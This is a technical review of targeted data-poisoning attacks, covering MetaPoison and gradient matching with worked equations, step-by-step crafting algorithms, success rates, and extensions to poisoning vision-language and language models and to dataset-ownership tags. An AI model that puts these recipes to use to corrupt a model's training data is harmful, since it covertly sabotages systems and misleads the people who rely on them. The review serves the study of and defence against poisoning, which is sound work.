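Meta-learning trains a model so that it can later learn new tasks quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method known as MAML, which looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps on a handful of examples give a good model for a new task. An inner loop takes those steps:

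$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. An outer loop computes the loss of $\theta'$ on fresh examples from the same task, averages this loss over many tasks, and changes the starting weights $\theta$ to reduce the average. This requires differentiating through the gradient step, which standard software can do.

MetaPoison keeps both of MAML's loops, but its outer loop adjusts the poisons' pixels to reduce the adversarial loss on the target. The inner loop is an ordinary training step on data that include the poisons. Networks with different random weights replace MAML's different tasks.

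Someone using MAML runs both loops, but the poisoner controls only the outer one. The victim runs the real inner loop later.

### One look-ahead step by hand

In a simple example, a model with a single weight $\theta$ predicts $\theta x$, and its loss is $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. The weight is currently 1, and the training step size is 0.1. The attacker has one poison at $x=1$ with the correct label 1, and wants the model to output 0 for a target that is also at $x=1$. The model currently outputs 1 for the target, so the adversarial loss is 0.5.

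The gradient of the training loss on the poison is $(\theta x-1)x$. After one training step, the weight and the adversarial loss are

$$\theta_1=1-0.1\,x(x-1),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\tfrac12\theta_1^2 .$$

At $x=1$ the model already fits the poison perfectly, so the training gradient is zero and the weight stays at 1. The poison has no effect yet. But the metagradient, the derivative of the adversarial loss after the step with respect to the poison, is not zero:

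$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{dx}=\theta_1\cdot(-0.1)(2x-1)=-0.1\quad\text{at }x=1.$$

The gradient is negative, so the attacker should increase $x$. Moving the poison to 1.5, with the label still 1, gives $\theta_1=1-0.1\times1.5\times0.5=0.925$ and cuts the adversarial loss from 0.50 to 0.43. Before the update, the model predicts 1.5 for a poison labelled 1, so training lowers the weight, which also lowers the output for the target.

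One training step leaves the target's output far from 0, but the victim trains on the poison repeatedly. If the model trained only on this poison, the weight would settle at 2/3 and the adversarial loss at 0.22. If it also trained on a clean example at $x=1$, labelled 1, the two examples would pull the weight in opposite directions and the adversarial loss would settle at 0.30.

For a real network, with poison images $X_p$ and current weights $\theta_0$, the one-step metagradient has the same form:

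$$\nabla_{X_p}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)=-\alpha\,\big[\nabla_{X_p}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1).$$

The bracketed term measures how each pixel changes the poisons' push on the weights, and the last factor measures how the weights affect the target. Both equal 1 in the example, which leaves $-0.1$.

### What "first-order" means here

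Huang and colleagues call MetaPoison a first-order method, which can mislead readers who know the term from meta-learning, where it usually refers to a shortcut. Differentiating MAML's inner step gives the identity matrix minus $\alpha$ times a matrix of second derivatives. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes first-order MAML as keeping only the identity. This takes little computation, and it can work because the starting weights carry over directly into the updated ones.

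The shortcut would make MetaPoison useless, because pixels influence the weights only through the training gradient, which the shortcut treats as a constant. In the hand-worked example, the metagradient would be 0 instead of $-0.1$. *Learning to Adapt for Stereo* (2019) has the same problem in computer vision. It uses a second network to weight the loss during adaptation to new scenes, and the shortcut cannot train that network because the network acts only through the inner gradients.

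In an earlier draft, Huang and colleagues use "first-order" to mean an approximation that looks only a few steps ahead. MetaPoison updates the poisons with Adam, a standard gradient method, and does not invert any matrix of second derivatives, but it still needs the mixed second derivatives in the bracket above.

### The algorithm

MetaPoison's inputs are the training set, the target, the label the attacker wants the target to receive, and the number of images to poison. The attacker knows the whole training set, which one of the paper's reviewers considered unrealistic. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, crafting works as follows.

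1. Train 24 surrogate networks from different random starts, the first for one epoch, the next for two, and so on up to 24.
2. Choose the base images. Huang and colleagues simply take the first ones in the poison class, for example the first 500 dogs.
3. Copy each surrogate's weights and train the copy for two steps on data that include the poisons. Record the adversarial loss on the target after the second step.
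4. Discard the copy and train the surrogate itself for one epoch on clean data. A surrogate that has passed its last epoch starts again from new random weights.
5. Average the 24 adversarial losses, differentiate the average with respect to the poisons' pixels, and update the pixels with Adam.
6. Push any pixel or colour change that exceeds its bound back to the limit.
7. Return to step 3, until the poisons have had 60 updates.

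The staggered surrogates make the poisons useful at many points in training, and the restarts expose them to new initialisations. The poisons are ineffective without an ensemble and work less often without restarts. However, the surrogates cover only about the first 24 epochs, while the victim models train for 200.

MetaPoison updates the surrogates' own weights only on clean data, so each look-ahead starts from a network that has not been trained on the poisons. Huang and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that this worked better than including the poisons in those updates. The victim does train on the poisons, so later in a real attack its weights will have drifted away from any that the surrogates had.

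Step 3 describes training on the full dataset, but the program uses batches of 125 images. With 500 poisons, each batch contains only 1.25 on average, so the program repeats the two-step look-ahead on new batches until it has gone through the whole dataset once.

MetaPoison alters each poison image in two steps, each with its own bound. First, a colour function may shift the image's colours slightly, for instance turning every pixel of one shade of green into a slightly yellower one. Huang and colleagues limit this shift to 0.04 in a colour space designed to reflect human perception, compared with 0.06 in the work that introduced colour functions. Then an added perturbation may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, the usual limit. Together, the two steps allow larger changes than an attack limited to $\varepsilon=8$ alone. In a test on one bird, poisons with tighter bounds of 0.02 and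 2 levels still had a notable effect.

Crafting 500 poisons takes about 6 GPU-hours, or 5 if the attacker loads pretrained surrogates. Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison (2 unrolled steps × 2 for differentiating through them × 60 updates × 24 surrogates), compared with 12,000 for feature collision. Their count excludes training the surrogates. Each surrogate trains for one clean epoch after each update, which adds 1,440 epochs in total, about as many as seven full training runs of the victim.

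### Why only two steps?

Huang and colleagues give several reasons, some stronger than others, why looking ahead two training steps should suffice even though the victim takes around 100,000.

They cite a theorem from *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, by Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018). Under certain conditions, differentiating through only the last $K$ steps of training gives an error that shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. For example, in the one-weight model at $x=1$, the metagradient for a look-ahead of $K$ steps is $-(1-0.9^K)$, while training to the end would give $-1$, a gap of $0.9^K$.

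| Steps of look-ahead | Metagradient | Share of the full gradient still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 90% |
| 2 | −0.19 | 81% |
| 9 | −0.61 | 39% |
| 12 | −0.72 | 28% |
| All | −1.00 | 0% |

In this example, the error shrinks exponentially, but most of the gradient is still missing after two steps. This is an exception to what Huang and colleagues infer from the theorem and the numerical argument below, which is that the first steps capture most of the gradient. The sign is still correct for any number of steps, and the attacker may need only the right direction, since Adam rescales its updates and the gradient's overall size has little effect on them. Shaban and colleagues also prove that, under stronger conditions, even a one-step gradient points in a direction that improves the full objective.

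The theorem's conditions do not hold for MetaPoison either. The theorem assumes that around the last steps of training, the loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. MetaPoison looks ahead from weights in the middle of training, when the network is probably far from such a point.

Huang and colleagues base their numerical argument, that errors grow with each extra step, on work by Maclaurin and colleagues. That work found that naively reversing a training run fails because every step rounds away some digits and the errors accumulate exponentially. But Maclaurin and colleagues solved this by storing the lost digits, and a look-ahead of a few dozen steps could avoid reversal by keeping its weights in memory. Long look-aheads have since become practical too. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* differentiates through a whole run after altering the training procedure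 to make the derivative better behaved.

A more convincing reason is that an exact gradient for one network would overfit the poisons to that network's training run. Huang and colleagues point to *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018), where solving the inner problem roughly, with few steps, gave better test accuracy than solving it more exactly. However, that experiment tuned a linear map for recognising handwritten characters, using only three training and three validation images per class, and the overfitting was to the validation images. It is reasonable to expect something similar with random starts, but the experiment does not show it.

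There is also evidence against short look-aheads. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied programs that tune the learning rate (the size of the training steps) by looking ahead. A lower learning rate damps the noise in training and so reduces the loss at once, but slows progress later. Even with a 100-step look-ahead, the programs set learning rates too low by several orders of magnitude.

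A poison could have the same flaw if it works well after two steps but later training undoes its effect. MetaPoison has some protection from this because no single push has to last. The poisons need to push in a useful direction at every stage, and the victim trains on each of them 200 times. Short-term results also strongly favored low learning rates in Wu and colleagues' work, and there is no obvious equivalent for poisons.

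The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' own test of different look-ahead lengths. Poisons crafted with one step were clearly worse, those crafted with two to nine steps were about equally good, and twelve steps did slightly better. They recommend two because it takes the least computation of the lengths that worked well. They do not explain why one step is too few, but the reason may be that a single step uses only the poisons' gradient at the current weights, while a second step also accounts for how that gradient changes once the poisons have moved the network. The test provides little evidence about much longer look-aheads, since twelve steps is still a tiny part of a training run.

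### Does the ensemble do the work?

MetaPoison, by Huang and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the published reviews, one reviewer could not tell whether the attack's advantage came from solving the bilevel problem or from using an ensemble of models. In the version this reviewer read, looking more than two steps ahead made the attack worse. That is odd if MetaPoison succeeds by approximating the bilevel problem, because a longer look-ahead should approximate it better. The later ablation shows a slight gain at twelve steps, which removes this inconsistency but does not settle whether the advantage comes from the look-ahead or the ensemble.

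Another reviewer doubted that the algorithm was a good approximation to the bilevel problem, and corrected a claim in the response from Huang and colleagues that Muñoz-González and colleagues unroll the whole of training. That attack also unrolls only part of it. The published paper gives the earlier look-ahead as 60 to 200 steps "for deep networks", which is not quite right. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 200 steps for a network with a single hidden layer of ten units, and 60 to 100 for linear models. MetaPoison looks fewer steps ahead and does so on many networks.

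Evidence from the crafting process partly supports the sceptics. In a test with frogs as poisons and an airplane as the target, Huang and colleagues tracked an adversarial loss that drops below zero exactly when the network gives the target the attacker's label. During crafting, the average loss after two look-ahead steps fell from about 9 to about 4 and stopped improving after roughly 25 updates, so the poisons did not flip the target within the look-ahead. Victims trained from scratch on the same poisons still gave the target the wrong label, because the poisons' small effects added up over many epochs. The poisons also kept getting more effective for up to 200 updates, long after the crafting loss had levelled off. The loss that MetaPoison minimises is therefore a poor guide to how well its poisons will work.

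However, the ensemble cannot explain everything, because the tests of look-ahead length used the same ensembling strategy throughout and going from one step to two still made a clear difference. A proper test to separate the two explanations would give feature collision the same 24 staggered, restarting surrogates and check whether it then works against networks trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues did not run that test, but Geiping and colleagues later ran a similar one. They compared several crafting objectives on the same single surrogate, using random crops and flips of the images in place of a large ensemble, and their own objective outperformed both feature collision and Bullseye Polytope. This suggests that the choice of objective matters even when the method for generalising to new networks is the same, although they did not test MetaPoison's objective in that way.

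After the response, the second reviewer thought that limiting the look-ahead and adding randomness produces poisons that generalise better than an exact solution would, and this seems about right. MetaPoison is more a search for poisons that push many different networks in a useful direction than a solver for the bilevel problem. The reviewer raised the score to 6 but still wanted a better justification of the method.

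### Success in fine-tuning and from scratch

To compare MetaPoison with feature collision, Huang and colleagues repeated the end-to-end fine-tuning test of Shafahi and colleagues, using dog images as poisons for bird targets and frog images for airplane targets. They turned off MetaPoison's colour shift because the earlier attack had none. MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images (0.05%). Feature collision had reached about 60% on bird targets with twice as many poisons, and it needed the overlay, which MetaPoison did not use.

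The attacker has a large advantage in this test because crafting starts from the same pretrained weights that the victim will use, so the attacker doesn't have to guess a random initialisation. In an even easier test, where the victim retrained only the last layer on photographs of dogs and fish, a single poison was enough for all ten targets.

Networks trained from scratch are harder to poison. For each pair of classes, Huang and colleagues crafted poisons for ten targets and trained six victim networks with each set, for 60 results per pair. With a budget of 1%, or 500 poisons, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the classes and the network design. ResNet20 classified the target birds as dogs in 72% of trials. Feature collision had failed completely in this setting. MetaPoison's success dropped most between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, but some attacks still worked at 0.01%, or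 five images. Even a single poisoned dog image occasionally made ResNet20 misclassify a target bird.

The 60 results are not independent, since six victims share each target and some targets are much easier to attack than others. For the 72% figure, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points if all 60 trials were independent and about 14 if the outcome depended only on the target. The true standard error lies between these values, so small differences between the success rates could easily be due to chance.

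The choice of classes also matters. Huang and colleagues tried every combination of poison class and target class on a tenth of CIFAR-10, with a 10% budget. Trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. The dog-bird and frog-airplane pairs were about average, so the main results probably don't come from a lucky choice of classes.

Even with the target and the poisons fixed, the attack's success depends heavily on the victim's random initialization and batch order. For one target bird, Huang and colleagues crafted six separate sets of 500 poisons and trained 300 victim models on each. The six sets performed almost identically, so crafting is reliable, but within each set only about half of the victims classified the bird as a dog.

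A victim would have trouble noticing the attack. Another test on the same bird trained 72 ResNet20 networks at each of three poison budgets (none, 0.5% and 5%), and the training and validation accuracy curves looked the same at all three. Only the adversarial loss on the bird differed, and a victim would have no reason to compute it. It rose to about 12 without poisons, stayed near zero at 0.5%, and fell to about −6 at 5%.

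These victim models were trained without data augmentation (random crops and flips) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Their validation accuracy settled at about 80%, which is low for this dataset. Augmentation reduced the attack's success somewhat but did not stop it. The attack also worked, at lower rates, on models trained by Google's Cloud AutoML service, whose design the attacker could not see.

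### Other goals with the same algorithm

Feature collision can only make the model give the target the same label as the poisons. MetaPoison only requires a loss to minimise, so its poisons can come from classes other than the one the attacker wants the model to assign to the target.

In what Huang and colleagues call self-concealment, the poisons come from the target's own class and make the network misclassify the target. For example, someone could submit altered photographs of themselves to a face recognition system so that it later fails to recognise a new one. With a 10% budget, which covers every training image of one class, the attack made networks misclassify bird targets in 100% of trials and airplane targets in 95%. Any wrong label counted as success, which is a looser standard than in the main tests. Poisoning every image of a class would be unrealistic for birds on the web, but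 someone attacking a face recognition system may well supply all the photographs of their own face.

The poisons can also be spread over many classes, which helps with datasets like ImageNet, where a single class may not have enough images to poison. Huang and colleagues poisoned images in all ten CIFAR-10 classes, using 1% of the dataset from each and again 10% in total, and tried to give a bird each of the nine wrong labels. The network chose the intended label 40–50% of the time on average. Random guessing would give 10%, and an unpoisoned network usually labels the bird correctly, so the attacker had real control over the label. However, this attack is much less efficient per poison than the main one.

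In the earlier draft, Huang and colleagues describe a related attack that alters only images of cars to make the network label a deer as a horse. It worked nearly as well as the ordinary attack. Feature collision cannot explain this result, because a car that coincided with the deer in feature space would pull the deer towards the label "car".

### Where the poisons sit in feature space

If MetaPoison does not depend on collisions, its poisons should not need to overlap with the target in feature space. Huang and colleagues tested this by plotting the last layer's features in two dimensions. The horizontal axis runs between the centres of the two classes, and the vertical axis comes from the classification layer's weights, so the plot shows what happens near the boundary between the classes.

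A two-dimensional plot of one successful fine-tuning attack with five poisons shows that, before fine-tuning, the poisons did not coincide with the target or lie within its class. After fine-tuning, the target had crossed the boundary into the poison class. Flattening many dimensions into two cannot make coinciding points look far apart, so the plot is good evidence that there was no collision in this attack.

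The plots for from-scratch training, from a successful attack with 50 poisons, are less clear-cut. The two classes overlapped at the start. As training separated them, the target drifted steadily from its own class towards the poison class, and the poisons lay on the side of their class nearest to the target's. In the finished network, the poisons were among the target's class in the early layers and moved to their own class only in the last layer, along with the target.

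Huang and colleagues conclude that the poisons take on features similar to the target's at every level, from edges and patches of colour to whole shapes, so that the network can no longer separate the two. This is closer to feature collision than the fine-tuning plot suggests, and it resembles how overlaid collision poisons pulled the target along with them when Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned every layer. MetaPoison may produce the same effect more subtly, through shared features that survive training and without a visible overlay. The layer plots are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning plot, because points that look close in two dimensions may be far apart in the full feature space.

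Because of this difference, the nearest-neighbour filters that can catch collision poisons might miss these. Huang and colleagues suggest this, but one reviewer noted that they had not tested any such filter. Huang and colleagues also see a possible weakness in the attack. The poisons and the target both stay with the target's class until the final layer and then switch, so a defender might be able to look for images that change class so late.

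## Gradient matching: poisons that push the weights as the target would

The easiest targeted attack adds the target to the training set with the attacker's label, but it fails if someone checks the labels. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues look for correctly labelled images that would have the same effect on training.

A mislabelled target affects the victim model only through the gradient it contributes,

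$$g_t(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

Moving the weights against this gradient makes the attacker's label more likely. If a set of ordinary-looking images contributed the same gradient, training would move the weights in the same way without the target being in the data. Geiping and colleagues therefore alter the poisons' pixels until the poisons' combined gradient points in the direction of $g_t$, a method they call gradient matching.

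### The objective and the algorithm

Ideally the poisons' gradient would equal $g_t$ in both direction and length at every point of training. That is infeasible because the length of a gradient changes dramatically as training proceeds, so the attack matches only the direction. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. For $P$ poisons, the attacker minimises

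$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Crafting works as follows.

1. Train or download one clean surrogate network and keep its weights fixed.
2. Choose $P$ training images that already carry the label the attacker wants for the target. To make a network call an otter a Labrador retriever, these are photographs of Labradors.
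3. Start each image with a random perturbation within the bound.
4. Randomly crop and flip the poisons, compute $\mathcal{B}$, update the pixels with a variant of Adam that uses only the sign of each change, and clip them to the bound. Do this 250 times.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

Feature collision compares images only in the network's last feature layer, whereas gradient matching involves all the layers because a gradient has one component for every weight.

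Without the perturbation bound, the method would lead back to the forbidden attack, since the best single poison would be the target itself, carrying the attacker's label. Geiping and other colleagues had earlier shown that an optimiser can often reconstruct an image from the direction of its gradient, so gradient matching could often recover the target.

On CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and a bound of 16 levels, the standard settings succeeded in 91% of trials. Cutting the optimisation from 250 steps to 50 lowered this to 40%. Matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions gave 61%, although it worked better on very narrow networks. These figures come from ten targets with eight victim models each and have standard errors of 6 to 11 percentage points.

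### An example with two weights

For example, a model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, with both weights currently 1, and its loss is $\tfrac12(\text{prediction}-y)^2$. Each example's gradient is its prediction error times its input $x$. The model outputs 1 for the target $(1,0)$, but the attacker wants 0, so the adversarial loss is 0.5 and its gradient is $g_t=(1,0)$. The base image is $(1,1)$, correctly labeled 2.1. The attacker changes its first pixel from 1 to 1.2 without changing the label.

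| | Model's output | Training gradient | Cosine with $g_t$ | Adversarial loss after one step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base image (1, 1) | 2.0 | (−0.10, −0.10) | −0.71 | 0.510 |
| Poison (1.2, 1) | 2.2 | (0.12, 0.10) | 0.77 | 0.488 |

Before the change, the model's output for the base image was slightly too low, so training on it raised both weights and made the attacker's goal harder to reach. The poison's output is slightly too high, so training on it lowers both weights and, with them, the target's output.

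However, the attacker computed this alignment at the weights $(1,1)$. At $(0.9,1)$, the model's output on the same poison is 2.08, below the poison's label, and the cosine drops to −0.77. Classifiers normally use a loss whose errors do not change sign in this way, but their gradients also change direction as the weights change.

### What alignment guarantees

Geiping and colleagues support the method with a proposition about a victim who trains by plain gradient descent. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the whole training loss at step $k$, $a_k$ the gradient of the adversarial loss, $\gamma_k$ the angle between them and $\alpha_k$ the step size. Assume that the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is bounded below and that its gradient changes by at most $C$ times the distance the weights move. One training step then gives

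$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k+1})\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k})-\alpha_k\|a_k\|\,\|g_k\|\cos\gamma_k+C\,\alpha_k^2\,\|g_k\|^2 .$$

The middle term is the attacker's gain from alignment, and the last term limits the damage from overshooting. The gain is larger whenever

$$\alpha_k\,C<\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|a_k\|}{\|g_k\|}.$$

In words, if the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart and the steps are small enough, ordinary training lowers the adversarial loss without the victim knowing. (The proposition in the main text has the ratio of lengths upside down, but the proof in the appendix has it right.)

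The stated conditions do not guarantee the proposition's further claim that the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks to zero if the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number. In the two-weight example, a victim who trains only on the poison with steps of 0.1 keeps a cosine of 0.77 throughout, and the adversarial loss falls at every step. But the loss levels off at about 0.45 because the poison's gradient vanishes once the model fits the poison's label. The proof does not cover such cases because it assumes that each step is about as large as the condition allows. Alignment therefore ensures that the adversarial loss falls, but not that it falls far enough to change the prediction.

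The proposition also assumes that the gradient of the whole training loss aligns with the target's, but the attack's objective $\mathcal{B}$ includes only the poisons' gradient. With a 1% budget, the other 99% of the examples also contribute to the weight updates.

The weakest premise, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge, is that alignment must hold at almost every weight vector the victim passes through. The attacker optimises it at only one, taken from a fully trained surrogate, while the victim starts from random weights. Geiping and colleagues have a theoretical reason to hope that alignment carries over: with no bound on the perturbation, the poison could become the target itself, and the gradients would agree at all weights. A bounded poison might keep part of that agreement, but we cannot tell how much from this argument.

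Geiping and colleagues therefore measured alignment during training. They trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and one on clean data, and in each epoch averaged the cosine similarity between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of each batch. Early in training, the average was positive for both networks. It stayed positive throughout training for the poisoned network but turned negative for the clean one, whose training was pushing the target away from the attacker's label. Because the batches contained clean images as well as poisons, this measurement tests the condition that the proposition requires.

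This comparison is good evidence that alignment can survive a fresh training run, though it is only one comparison. The choice of surrogate weights also matters. With a bound of 16 levels, a surrogate trained for 20 epochs could be enough, but with a bound of 8, the poisons improved as the surrogate trained longer.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, put a limit on how quickly alignment can wear off. They study fine-tuning, where the attacker knows the starting weights $\theta_0$. Let $T(\theta)$ be a score that is negative when the model prefers the attacker's answer, and let $A_0$ be the inner product of its gradient with the full training gradient at $\theta_0$. After $H$ steps of size $\eta$,

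$$T(\theta_H)\le T(\theta_0)-H\eta\,(A_0-\varepsilon_H),\qquad \varepsilon_H=\frac{\eta}{2}\big[L_A\,G\,(H-1)+L_T\,G^2\big].$$

$G$ bounds the length of the training gradient, and $L_A$ and $L_T$ bound how fast the alignment and the score's gradient change as the weights move. The guaranteed benefit grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the allowance for drift grows roughly with the square of that number. The guarantee can therefore cover a short fine-tuning run that starts well aligned, but it cannot explain the attack's success when the model is trained from scratch, because the run is long and the attacker does not know $\theta_0$.

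### Why it costs less than unrolling

MetaPoison retrains its surrogates for two steps on the full mixture of clean and poisoned data every time it updates the poisons. Gradient matching never updates the surrogate. It computes $g_t$ from one image and $g_p$ from the poisons alone, then differentiates once more to find how each pixel affects $g_p$. The attacker therefore doesn't need the rest of the victim's training set.

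Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. They count two unrolled epochs and one clean epoch per update, double the total to account for the extra differentiation, and multiply by 60 updates and 24 surrogates. Pretraining the surrogates adds a few hundred epochs. The doubling should not apply to the clean epoch, since the attacker does not differentiate through it, so about 7,500 is a better estimate.

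Gradient matching runs 250 steps for each of eight restarts, which makes 2,000 passes over the poisons if each step uses all of them. That equals 20 epochs over the full training set for a 1% budget and two epochs for a 0.1% budget. Each pass takes longer than in ordinary training because of the second differentiation, but the total computation is still hundreds of times smaller than MetaPoison's.

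In return, the attacker gives up looking further ahead. If the victim takes one small step $\alpha$ against a gradient $g$, the adversarial loss changes by approximately

$$-\alpha\,\langle g_t,\,g\rangle .$$

Making this inner product large is equivalent to looking ahead one training step, and gradient matching does this except that it ignores the gradients' lengths. One step is enough for gradient matching, but when Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison with different look-aheads, one step was clearly worse than two. These results are compatible because the two methods use different surrogates and optimisation, but no test has isolated the reason for the difference. One possible reason is that gradient matching uses a fully trained surrogate, whose gradients resemble those late in the victim's training more closely than the gradients of MetaPoison's partly trained surrogates do.

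### ImageNet from scratch

Gradient matching requires less computation than MetaPoison, which made ImageNet a feasible target. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet for a ResNet-18. Gradient matching took less than four GPU-hours with a publicly available pretrained network. The researchers then trained new networks from random weights on the poisoned data for 40 epochs.

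With a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8 levels, the attack made a ResNet-18 assign the attacker's label to the target in 80% of trials. It also worked on other common networks, including ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16 levels. This was the first targeted attack to succeed on networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet.

The 80% figure is imprecise because Geiping and colleagues usually used ten random targets per experiment and, on ImageNet, trained only one victim model for each. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 94%. The result still shows that the attack works at this scale, since random errors would almost never produce the intended label out of 1,000.

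The budget is also large relative to a single class, since 0.05% of ImageNet is roughly half the images in the class that supplies the poisons. An attacker who could alter only a few images in that class would be much less likely to succeed.

The attack can work even when many of the poisons are missing. All five attacks succeeded when victims trained on a random half of the poisoned dataset, and three of five succeeded when victims trained on only 30%. When the surrogate had also trained on only part of the data, four of five succeeded at 50% and three of five at 30%.

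Attacking several targets at once is harder, because the gradients of unrelated images point in different directions. On CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and a bound of 16, the success rate per target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36% with four. With 16 targets and a 4% budget, it was 18%. The single-target attack lowered clean validation accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Gradient matching remains a standard test for defences, and *SAGE* uses it as an attack on models trained from scratch.

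### Fine-tuning from known weights

An attacker who knows the victim's starting weights can compute gradients at the exact weights where training will begin. Jian and Yang use this advantage against vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Developers often fine-tune these models with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In one attack, the poisons are photographs of green traffic lights, with "green" correctly marked as better than "red". The attacker alters the pixels so that training on the photographs makes the model call red lights green.

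With 2% of the preference data poisoned and perturbations limited to 8 levels, a two-billion-parameter model classified 98% of unseen red lights as green. Under the same limits, it identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in 80% of photographs. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and feature collision succeeded only 2% and 12.5% of the time on the two tasks. These attacks are broader than the single-target attack on ImageNet because they work on a whole category of images without a trigger. They are easier in one respect, because the victim fine-tunes public weights for just two epochs.

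*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses Koh and Liang's earlier influence formula, which places the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives between the two gradients. Gradient matching leaves this inverse out. Including it should give a better estimate of where training will settle, as long as the weights stay near the point where the attacker computed it.

Rosser and colleagues altered 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and retrained a small network for only its last epoch. Over 2,000 trials, the share of test images that received the attacker's chosen label rose from 10% to 37%. The effect generally weakened as they retrained for longer, up to a full run from scratch. More accurate information about one set of weights evidently does not replace gradient alignment throughout training. In a small language model, the attack shifted probabilities but changed the top prediction at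 only about 0.1% of the tested positions.

### Tracing who trained on a dataset

Gradient matching can also help dataset owners find out whether someone has trained on their data. In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) have the owner generate secret keys, each pairing a random-noise image with a random label. Before publishing the dataset, the owner alters a few photographs in it so that their gradients match those of the keys. A model trained on the data should then tend to give the noise images their secret labels, although the dataset contains neither the noise images nor any wrong labels.

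Because the labels are random, the owner can run a statistical test. If a model was not trained on the data, each key's label has a 1% chance of being among the model's top ten predictions out of 1,000 labels. The owner counts the keys whose labels appear in the top ten and computes the probability of getting at least that many by chance. The test requires only the model's top predictions, not its weights.

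Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, changing pixel values by at most 16 levels, and trained four vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) from scratch. Each model passed the test on eight or nine of the ten keys, which would happen by chance less than once in $10^{14}$ tries, and accuracy did not suffer. Detection failed when they altered only 0.01% of the images, and it was much weaker when the surrogate and the suspect model had different architectures.

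The poisons made the secret label the model's top prediction for only one key in ten. When test photographs replaced the noise, this never happened, and only 27.5% of the labels reached the top ten. Tracing a dataset is therefore easier than the original attack, because a small shift on many keys is enough and a network does not strongly favor any label for noise. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) adapts the method to sound recordings.

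Text is harder to poison this way because it consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed slightly by following a gradient as a pixel can. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each position in a poison a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A language model normally turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The attacker feeds the model a weighted average of the embeddings instead, with random noise added in a way that still allows differentiation (the Gumbel-Softmax trick). The attacker can then adjust the probabilities gradually until the poison's gradient matches that of a secret sequence, and finally draw real tokens from them.

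The secret is a prompt of random tokens followed by a random response. Bouaziz and colleagues scattered the poisons through the training text, with repetitions, and trained new models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Although the poisons made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, the models ranked the secret response's tokens among the most likely continuations of the secret prompt. For the largest model, the probability of such a match by chance was around $10^{-55}$. The models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change noticeably.

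The full secret sequence never appeared in the training data, but parts of it may have. One poison that Bouaziz and colleagues show repeats words from the end of its secret, including "fulfil" and "Walter". This overlap probably helps, but it cannot explain the whole effect, because a simpler attack that paired tokens from the prompt and the response inside random text worked far less well.

The text poisons are mostly gibberish, whereas the poisoned photographs were barely altered. An off-the-shelf quality filter flagged every text poison. The experiment shows that gradient matching can teach a language model something its training data do not contain, but it does not show that the attack can go unnoticed.

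Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, produce more natural text by training a second language model to write the data instead of editing tokens directly. They reward each text it writes according to a metagradient, which measures how giving that text more weight in training would change the final model. In one test, the generator learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training on the paraphrases encoded a QR code in a model's weight changes.

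If the look-ahead is a single step of plain gradient descent, this reward reduces to the inner product of gradients on which gradient matching is based. In these experiments, rewards that accounted for Adam's updates worked, but rewards based on plain gradient descent did not, even when the final model was trained with Adam. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, so matching raw gradients may work less well on them than on image classifiers trained with stochastic gradient descent.

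## Why poisons made on one network work on another

An attacker can train a network of their own on the poisoned data and check whether it mislabels the target. If it does, the attacker may conclude that the attack will also work on the victim. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The result does not depend on the random starting weights or the batch order, since the victim's will be different.
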